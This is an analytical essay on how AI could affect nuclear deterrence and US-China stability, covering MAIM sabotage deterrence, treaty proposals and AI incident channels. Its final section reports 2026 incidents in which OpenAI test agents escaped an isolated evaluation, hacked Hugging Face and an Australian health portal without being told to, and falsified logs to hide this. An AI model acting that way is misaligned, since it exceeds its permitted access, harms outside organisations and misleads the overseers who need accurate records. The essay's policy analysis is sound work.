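If a state has 300 nuclear missiles and its rival's best attack would destroy 90 percent of them, the remaining 30 could still wreck the rival's largest cities. If the rival spends heavily and learns to destroy 95 percent, 15 remain and attacking is still ruinous, so its better forces don't let it do anything new. Wohlstetter had shown that a large force might not survive an attack. Jervis argued in 1979 that nuclear superiority didn't matter once both sides' forces could survive one.

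This is why a weaker state can win the kind of auction that Fearon compared a nuclear crisis to. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. He said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on the issues Russia cares about most.

The American government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation. On this view, being able to destroy more of a rival's missiles is worthwhile even if some survive, because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A president who thinks this way would care about being able to destroy 95 percent of the missiles instead of 90, and so about an AI lead that made this possible.

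### How hard it would be to disarm China

China has more to fear than the United States from better tracking, because its force is smaller. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, well above Kupchan's figure for 2020. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700, including 1,670 long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, think that up to 34 may be with its operational forces.

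A surprise attack on the storage sites would therefore be China's worst case. Kristensen and colleagues consider it unlikely, because a nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of tension in which China could load its missiles. They also think no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, since it hides launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas.

Having more missiles also helps the defender. If an attacker has the same chance k of destroying each missile, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all n is kⁿ.

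| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | practically zero |
| 99% | 60% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% |

China may have assigned missiles to more than 300 of its 475 intercontinental missile launchers. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles would still expect three to survive. In practice the attempts would not be independent. If a single AI system picked out the targets, the same kind of decoy might fool it fifty times. Complete success would then be more likely than the table shows, but so would a disastrous failure that left dozens of missiles intact.

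China's new silos make the attacker's task harder still. China has built about 350 since 2020, most of them in three desert fields. Aiming two warheads at each would take about 700, some 40 percent of the long-range warheads that the United States has deployed. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them. But American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption in the missile force had left some silos with lids that did not open properly.

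### The case that AI could expose hidden weapons

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think that nuclear forces are easier to destroy than most people assume. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and they renewed the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In 2017 they found that modern missiles were far more accurate than those of the Cold War. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a small warhead that causes little fallout.

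In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at an American think tank, argues that the high cost of finding and destroying nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. He thinks that if AI did most of the design and engineering work, military hardware could cost the country leading in AI a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford radar satellites that detect mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the first attack. With small warheads, the attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and Pimpale thinks governments have shown they are willing to start wars that kill that many people.

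Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving. He uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs. He replies that production includes a lot of engineers' time, and that military products carry extra paperwork that AI could do.

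His example of missile defence has a similar gap. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI made the interceptor ten times cheaper, the two would cost the same, and the attacker could regain the advantage with cheap decoys. For defence to win easily, he assumes the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

Ding and Jiang fear the combination of attack and defence more than either alone. In the example of 300 missiles, an American attack that left three intact would not be safe for Washington, but it might look safe if a missile shield could probably stop those three. Ding and Jiang point to US Missile Defense Agency work on AI that tells warheads from decoys, and to secret American projects that use AI to look for signs of a missile launch. They also show how China can respond without matching American AI, with mobile missiles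 that carry several warheads and with better concealment.

### What the sceptics say

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will make hidden weapons easier to find but, like Fearon, doubt that it will make any leader sure of finding them all. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and low-frequency sound travels far but gets lost in the noise of ships and currents. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI system could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the submarine's owner could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or interfere with the sensors.

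History partly supports them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. China has since been fitting its submarines with longer-range missiles, which let them stay closer to home, where its own navy can protect them.

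Mobile launchers are more exposed, because states already hold huge numbers of satellite images that AI can search faster than people can. But netting, dummy vehicles and faster driving are cheap ways to hide them. The RAND scholar Edward Geist thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding, by improving deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with more pessimistic ones.

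Missile defence is the least promising route. An interceptor must hit a target moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and an attacker can add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's. A state that doubted its missiles would get through could also use other means of delivery, such as underwater drones released near a port.

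Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more about command systems, especially if AI makes cyberattacks much stronger. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government is gone. China seems more exposed because it sends orders through one body, the Central Military Commission, and would have to move most of its warheads by road or rail before it could fire them. A cyberattack that delayed the order by a few hours might do more harm to China than to a country whose missiles were ready. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network beforehand, and a failed attempt might look like the start of a nuclear war.

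Like Fearon's argument, the sceptics' case weakens if AI improves faster than the other side can respond. The danger would be greatest if the improvement were invisible. China would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice that American computers had become better at interpreting old sensor data. China therefore has a reason to prepare for improvements it cannot confirm, which makes an arms race more likely even if its missiles are safe.

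Some of these preparations would make a crisis more dangerous. A government that fears for its missiles may let lower-ranking officers launch them, or plan to fire before the enemy's warheads land. China is building the satellites it would need to fire on warning, and its missile troops have practised something similar. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear whether this was a nuclear unit. Kristensen and colleagues note that a larger arsenal might also calm Beijing, which would worry less about losing all its weapons.

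### Whether AI has a second strike of its own

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to think about AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, thinks the comparison is most useful as a source of concepts. Deterrence and stability are useful ideas for any contest in which rivals fear both losing and catastrophe, and the few firms that make advanced chips resemble the few sources of bomb-grade uranium. The comparison is weaker as a guide to policy, because AI is a general technology rather than one kind of weapon, private companies develop it, and software is much harder to count than warheads. Hatz argues that it is still useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

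The most important difference for a second strike is that fifteen surviving missiles would still devastate the attacker, while a country left with 5 percent of its computers would only be far behind. In Waltz's terms, computing power is relative, unlike nuclear weapons, because its value depends on how much the rival has. Four things might still give a country that trails in AI some of the protection that submarines give a nuclear power.

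**The laggard's nuclear weapons.** A country that loses the AI race can still threaten nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. The threat of retaliation would deter an invasion or an attempt to overthrow the government. It would do little against smaller pressures, such as a lost export market or a slow series of cyberattacks, because no single step would justify a nuclear war.

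The threat is also limited by China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which, taken literally, rules out a nuclear reply to anything but a nuclear attack. The Pentagon doubts that China would keep this promise if defeat over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule, or if a conventional attack threatened China's nuclear force. That doubt helps to deter Washington, but it leaves both sides unsure what would trigger a nuclear response. The threat also works only while the leading country's AI has not made the nuclear force vulnerable.

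If a follower could steal or imitate every new model within weeks, a monopoly would hardly be worth racing for. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that even with such security, AI secrets would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

Copying the leader's model ends the leader's exclusive control of it but does not punish the leader, and it gives the follower no extra chips to run the model on. Suppose the leader's chips need one month to search the follower's networks for weaknesses, and the follower has a tenth as many chips. Even if the follower stole the model on the first day, its own search would take ten months, leaving it exposed for nine months after the leader had finished. A leader that expected theft might also keep its best model hidden, or use it sooner.

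A government can keep copies of a trained model in many places at almost no cost. Keeping enough chips after an attack on its data centres is harder. Suppose a country spreads its chips evenly over ten sites, each with an independent 30 percent chance of surviving. The chance of losing all ten is less than 3 percent, and on average three would survive. Those three could still run existing models, but a training run that had needed all ten would take more than three times as long. If the country also had 300 missiles and 30 percent survived, it could still fire 90.

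Backups would therefore discourage a strike by reducing what it could achieve. They wouldn't give the victim a way to retaliate, and each extra copy would give spies another one to steal. They would also protect both the leader and the follower, which would weaken any attempt to keep the peace by threatening sabotage.

**Guaranteed access.** The leading power could promise to share its AI, one of the reassurances Mueller suggested for averting a strike. Hatz describes proposals of this kind modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. One, called NPT+, would let only a limited number of states have the most advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits with other states.

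Access to the leader's AI through the leader's own computers would fail when the follower needed it most, because the leader could switch it off. To make a promise it could not take back, the leader would have to let the follower hold a working copy of the AI and enough chips to run it, which would give up most of its lead. Pimpale notes that a leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the other side.

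Nuclear history suggests that rivals share access to a technology after they become vulnerable to each other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union refused because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. By the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. US restrictions on chip exports to China now work against shared access to AI, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that an American offer of such access would also preserve American dominance.

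## Judging whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace

A country that trails in AI has no dependable way to punish the leader after losing the race, so it may try to stop the leader from winning. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed using that threat as a deterrent, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for AI dominance, and this threat would discourage both from starting one.

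Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would interrupt a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to serve for some years, until states can move to something more stable. MAIM in effect makes preventive strikes a rule that both sides know in advance. This would help keep the peace if it made such attacks rarer, but would threaten it if it only made them more acceptable.

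### A standoff that starts by itself

The three authors think that MAIM needs no treaty to begin. A rival that builds superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control and endangers everyone if it doesn't, so other states have a reason to interfere either way. The authors think these states also have the means. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

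*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage as an escalation ladder. States would begin with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. To keep escalation under control, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke them, allow inspections, and leave their AI projects exposed enough for a rival to disrupt. It also recommends building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

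If such a standoff arises naturally, there should be some sign of it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the most advanced AI development, asks in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* why no state had gone beyond export controls to slow its rival's AI. Outsiders wouldn't see secret sabotage, so the lack of public cases proves little. But governments also don't talk as if they were in such a standoff. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that training a model counts as normal business while firing missiles at a data centre does not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that opinions change with circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

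Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is for now more a proposal than a description of how the United States and China behave, though its proponents may be right about the future. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, explains that the incentive for sabotage depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. Beijing would therefore have reason to sabotage American projects only if it expected to fall far behind, and so far it does not seem to expect that.

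### Where the line would be

A threat deters only if the rival knows what to avoid. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which he and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". Abecassis thinks this comes too late, because by then a state might be close to a decisive advantage and its rival would have almost no time to react.

He also thinks companies would approach the line without aiming for it. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, and better tools can improve a model after it is finished. Because AI's share of the research can rise gradually, no single step would look serious enough to justify an attack, a problem strategists call salami slicing.

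Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at the old pace. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. This supports Hendrycks in one respect, since the dangerous acceleration comes near the end. But a foreign intelligence service would have to tell 90 percent from 99 percent, which even the company doing the research might find hard.

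Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the line that would trigger retaliation is vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act, and that talks and inspections could establish earlier lines.

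The power grid is a weak comparison because a vague threat works best against acts that are rare and easy to recognise. Everyone would know if the grid went down, and no foreign company makes money by almost taking it down. But AI companies move closer to the point where a rival might sabotage them whenever they release a better programming model, and their customers pay them to do it.

### Seeing it crossed

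In August 2025 AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an objection to Hendrycks's proposal. Arnold argued that rivals would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, and could miss progress from better algorithms. The strong, cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spies also have a lot to watch, because about a dozen American laboratories do frontier work, some at several sites.

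A government could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI program. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance, or it might overlook a new kind of model until it was too late. Spying would raise tension, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false reports understating its AI's abilities.

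False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the rival is making a bid for dominance. The spies detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In a thousand such years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about one alarm in three would be real. If a real bid would certainly succeed, that is still above the 24 percent chance at which a strike became worthwhile in the earlier example. A government that reasoned correctly from the odds could therefore strike after every alarm, and most of its strikes would hit harmless projects.

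Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that the threat of sabotage would at least give each side a way to press the other for inspections, and that researchers are developing tools for checking what data centres do. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state cannot make a convincing threat if it cannot detect when its rival crosses a red line, yet it is supposed to use that threat to get the inspections it needs to detect this. It could threaten other targets, such as the rival's other industries, but that would look like blackmail.

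The two governments could break the circle if each wanted inspections for its own reasons. Otherwise the reply only partly answers Arnold, because ignorance does more harm when both sides have a policy of acting on suspicion.

### Stopping the project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably work. Nuclear weapons reliably destroy what they hit, but the owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it or train the model somewhere else. New methods may also let developers spread training over many sites or run it in places that are hard to attack. MIRI adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably reached only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. In the superintelligence war games Abecassis took part in,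 the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other but only slowed the work down, though he notes that these games are a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined rival, but they think it would still be useful because the rival would have to move money from research to protection. A comment defending the proposal, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model arguably counts as sabotage too, since it narrows the gap.

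A delay can matter a great deal, though not always in the way a saboteur wants. In the earlier race, the leader is six months ahead and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Without sabotage, the leader finishes four models in about 11 months, before the follower has finished one. If sabotage makes the leader work at half speed while the follower works normally, both finish their first model in month 12. The follower then completes its fourth after about 17 months, while the original leader is still on its second.

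In that case sabotage would only transfer the runaway lead to the other side, and the former leader would then have a strong reason to sabotage in return. If sabotage slowed both sides equally, so that each took twice as long, the leader would still gain a runaway lead. Sabotage can therefore give the two sides more time, but they would need to agree on how to use it.

### Believing the threat

In the first detailed criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr restates their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a leader would be unlikely to start a war based on uncertain reports about software. A state that reached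 superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop, because halting a project loses the state roughly what sabotage would. If a project costs 10, success is worth 100, and giving up is worth nothing, the state should race when it sees more than a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage. To deter it, the saboteur has to be at least 90 percent reliable. If the saboteur also threatens punishment that would lose the state another 50, the state should race only if it sees more than a 40 percent chance of escaping. Punishment makes the threat stronger, but it means attacking things unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers far more likely to end in open war.

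The same calculation shows why neither side could rely on threats alone. If a state would lose 50 by giving up, because its rival might then win, it should race even with a 7 percent chance of escaping sabotage and punishment. Each government would also need some confidence that the other was holding back.

The saboteur also has to fear retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem with such threats. They note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The threat of sabotage would then fail because the United States had deterred China from carrying it out.

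Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can trace it. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that sabotage would be self-defence. But the claim about tracing fits badly with the rest of their scheme. They want each step on the ladder to show the rival how worried the other side is. Untraceable sabotage may slow a project, but it can't serve as a warning because the rival doesn't know who is responsible.

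They say that if the rival pressed on and protected its project, this would confirm that its intentions were hostile. That inference seems too quick, because companies also protect their models against criminals, and every operator has had reasons to build stronger data centres since Iran bombed Amazon's in the Gulf.

### What happens in a quiet year

Deterrence should also be safe when nobody is misbehaving. The RAND researchers expected each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". The ability to sabotage may also lose its value. If a rival starts moving its computers underground, or seems close to an AI that could defend itself, the other side has a reason to act before its chance disappears. American bombers crowded together in the 1950s created the same temptation to act early.

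Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides keeping the ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the danger comes from the race, and that a secret race between heavily protected projects would be worse. They may be right, but an uncontrolled race isn't the only alternative to MAIM.

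Mazarr proposes another, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using new AI abilities to subjugate other countries. It would also work much harder to know what rivals were doing, and keep investing so as never to fall decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to hurt by protecting power and water systems, improving computer security, and hiding or spreading out its AI facilities. The aim is to be able to retaliate after any attack, as with nuclear weapons. The Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, who was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, is similar.

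The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps over a long period, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and not in others, so that no moment would let one state take everything. He acknowledges that a single sharp threshold would change this. He plays down another weakness, which is that if both countries keep investing so as not to fall behind, they are racing, even if their motives are defensive. The plan's promise of restraint also has the problem Fearon and Powell identified, because nobody could enforce it. The protective measures are more dependable because they would work even if the promise failed.

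The two schemes could do harm if each country followed a different one. Under MAIM, moving a data centre underground looks like a bid for dominance, while under Mazarr's plan it is a sensible precaution. If Washington followed Mazarr's plan and Beijing followed MAIM, Beijing might attack before the underground site was finished.

Whether sabotage or protection is more useful depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, there is little reason to rush into sabotage, and protection has time to work. If AI could run away in days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, neither approach would leave much time to react. Sabotage has its best chance when a breakthrough takes months, which is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to see and interrupt it.

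### A threat behind an agreement

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if the threat of sabotage were used to enforce a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that signatories should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Abecassis also prefers to draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to track AI chips and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how much of a company's research is done by AI. But the world would also give up or delay some benefits of better AI.

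The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a similar bargain called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists the two countries' choices as racing, sabotage, slowing down, shutting down and making a deal, and Plan A is the deal. If the deal failed, sabotage would be among the dangers each side faced. This gives the country in the lead a reason to negotiate, since it cannot count on being left alone to enjoy its advantage.

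Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

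The tracked chips would outnumber the missing ones by about 66 to one. A secret project could not keep up by ordinary means, so cheating would be less tempting and sabotage less necessary. But a training method that needed only a sixty-sixth of the computing power would remove this advantage. A reader of the announcement argued that researchers would probably find such a method. AI Futures Project replied that the plan also tries to slow down work on algorithms.

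A treaty would define more clearly what would trigger an attack and make attacking a violator look more legitimate. It would do less to make US and Chinese threats against each other credible. Together, the two countries could plausibly threaten a secret data centre in a small country, but neither could easily bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons.

The bargain may be hard to reach. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's own authors gave something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happened.

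### Two watchers or several

Deterrence by threat of sabotage would be easier in some ways with only two powers. They would need to settle only one set of red lines, and each would know that no one else would act against the other's project. The risk of a mistaken attack would also be lower. Suppose each power has a 5 percent chance per year of attacking any given rival's project on a false alarm. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is then about 10 percent with two powers and about 64 percent with five.

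However, more rivals would make the threat more reliable. A forbidden project would survive half the time if one rival had an even chance of stopping it, but only about 6 percent of the time if four rivals each tried independently with the same odds. The buck-passing Waltz described weakens this advantage, since each rival might leave the dangerous work to the others.

But a world with two AI powers could have more than two saboteurs, because attacking a data centre is much easier than building a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might consider a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If one such country also watched both projects, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack in the example would rise from 10 to about 19 percent. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective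 Altruism Forum, would deliberately bring in other states, such as France and Britain, to help set up shared monitoring and enforcement.

Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on every step of the ladder and still face sabotage by a government that had no part in the talks. If an American training run then failed, the Americans would suspect China first, even if Russia had done it.

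## Handling an AI accident that looks like an attack

A government can suspect an attack even when nobody has ordered one. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, for instance by searching websites and running programs. The two best-documented victims were an American company and the government of an American ally. Neither had reason to fear a war with the United States, but China would have if American agents had broken into its computers.

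### Two break-ins

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in mid-July that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through its systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but not who was running the system or which model was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

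The intruders were OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and gone looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion began on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company admitted its part the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Similarly, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

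Attribution, the work of identifying who is behind an attack, took nine days. Hugging Face used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. But only OpenAI's records could show who had started the agents and why, and OpenAI was slow to look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed warning signs for weeks. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp the extent of the problem.

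The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and on 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took some unpublished data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. The Australian government's own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only by going back over billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct the delays:

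| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency (10 September) | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 |

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email then went to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. So the news took three months to get from one friendly country to another, even though the company reported it voluntarily.

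### The same agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose American and Chinese warships are shadowing each other near Taiwan while an American company tests an AI agent by asking it to compare what countries spend on hospitals. The agent can't find the Chinese figures, so it breaks into a hospital network in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. From there it gets into the local power company's network. Along the way it overloads a server, and the hospital loses access to its patient records for a day.

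Beijing would see an intruder working through the night, faster than any human team could, using stolen passwords and ordinary commercial services outside China. It might also find falsified logs, since the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA. An investigator would normally take a falsified log as proof of guilt. The intruder's presence in the power network would look even worse, because a state that planned to cut the power in a war would start by getting in quietly. Identifying the model might not show who was behind the intrusion, since anyone can run an open-weight model and companies test one another's models.

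Washington would probably not know at first that an AI agent had caused the incident. The president could ask the intelligence agencies and the military whether they were responsible and truthfully tell Beijing that they were not. Nine or 54 days later, a company might discover from its own records that its agent had caused it. The president's statement would then look like a lie, and Beijing would give the next one less weight.

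Beijing could not wait that long to decide whether to disconnect the hospital, accuse Washington, retaliate or put its forces on alert. Suppose that going on alert does 10 units of harm whether or not there is an attack, while being caught unprepared by a real attack does 100. Beijing should then go on alert if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of an attack, even though at that level nine out of ten alerts would be false alarms. American commanders would see Chinese forces go on alert for no reason they knew of, and would face the same calculation. Washington would also have to decide whether to make every AI company stop its tests, and whether to tell Beijing about a suspicion that might prove false.

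The United States could also misread a Chinese accident. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that a group of investigators with roots in California said in October that it had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent, seeking information from a map app. Tencent found no deliberate targeting and said the activity came from its evaluations of other developers' models. That may well be true, but an American officer could easily mistake automated collection of map data for reconnaissance.

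### Why the usual reassurances fail

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing argues that where trust is low, a malfunction can look like a coordinated attack, and that the speed of AI systems leaves less time to find out which it is. She concludes that trust has become essential to stability. But trust takes years to build, and a government in a crisis has to work with whatever evidence it can get.

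A denial is poor evidence because an innocent government and a guilty one would both issue it. If Beijing thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate, a denial leaves that figure unchanged. Evidence counts only if a guilty government would be unlikely to provide it. One example is a warning about a break-in that the victim has not yet noticed, like the one OpenAI gave Australia. Suppose an innocent government would give such a warning half the time, and a guilty one only one time in fifty, because it would lose its way in. The warning would then cut Beijing's estimate from 80 percent to about 14 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because a spy might sacrifice one way in to protect a better one. The same information would be much weaker evidence once the hospital's records had gone down, because by then a guilty government would have every reason to call the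 break-in an accident.

Retaliation could also cause new accidents. Brookings researchers point out that each side may respond with more AI-enabled military systems, which could also fail. If each exchange carried an independent 5 percent chance of a new accident, the chance of at least one over six exchanges would be about 26 percent.

### What a channel needs behind it

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel will be of little use unless companies first report incidents to their own governments, because Washington can't warn Beijing about a break-in that an American company has kept to itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, also says each government would need to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents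 before the two could agree on when to notify each other.

If companies had to report a suspected break-in rather than a confirmed one, most of the 29 days in the Australian case would disappear, but there would be more false alarms. The 54 days before that would remain unless companies also had to check what their agents had been doing. China may find such reporting harder than the United States would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". But Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They would start the channel now, because waiting for both countries to build good reporting systems might take too long.

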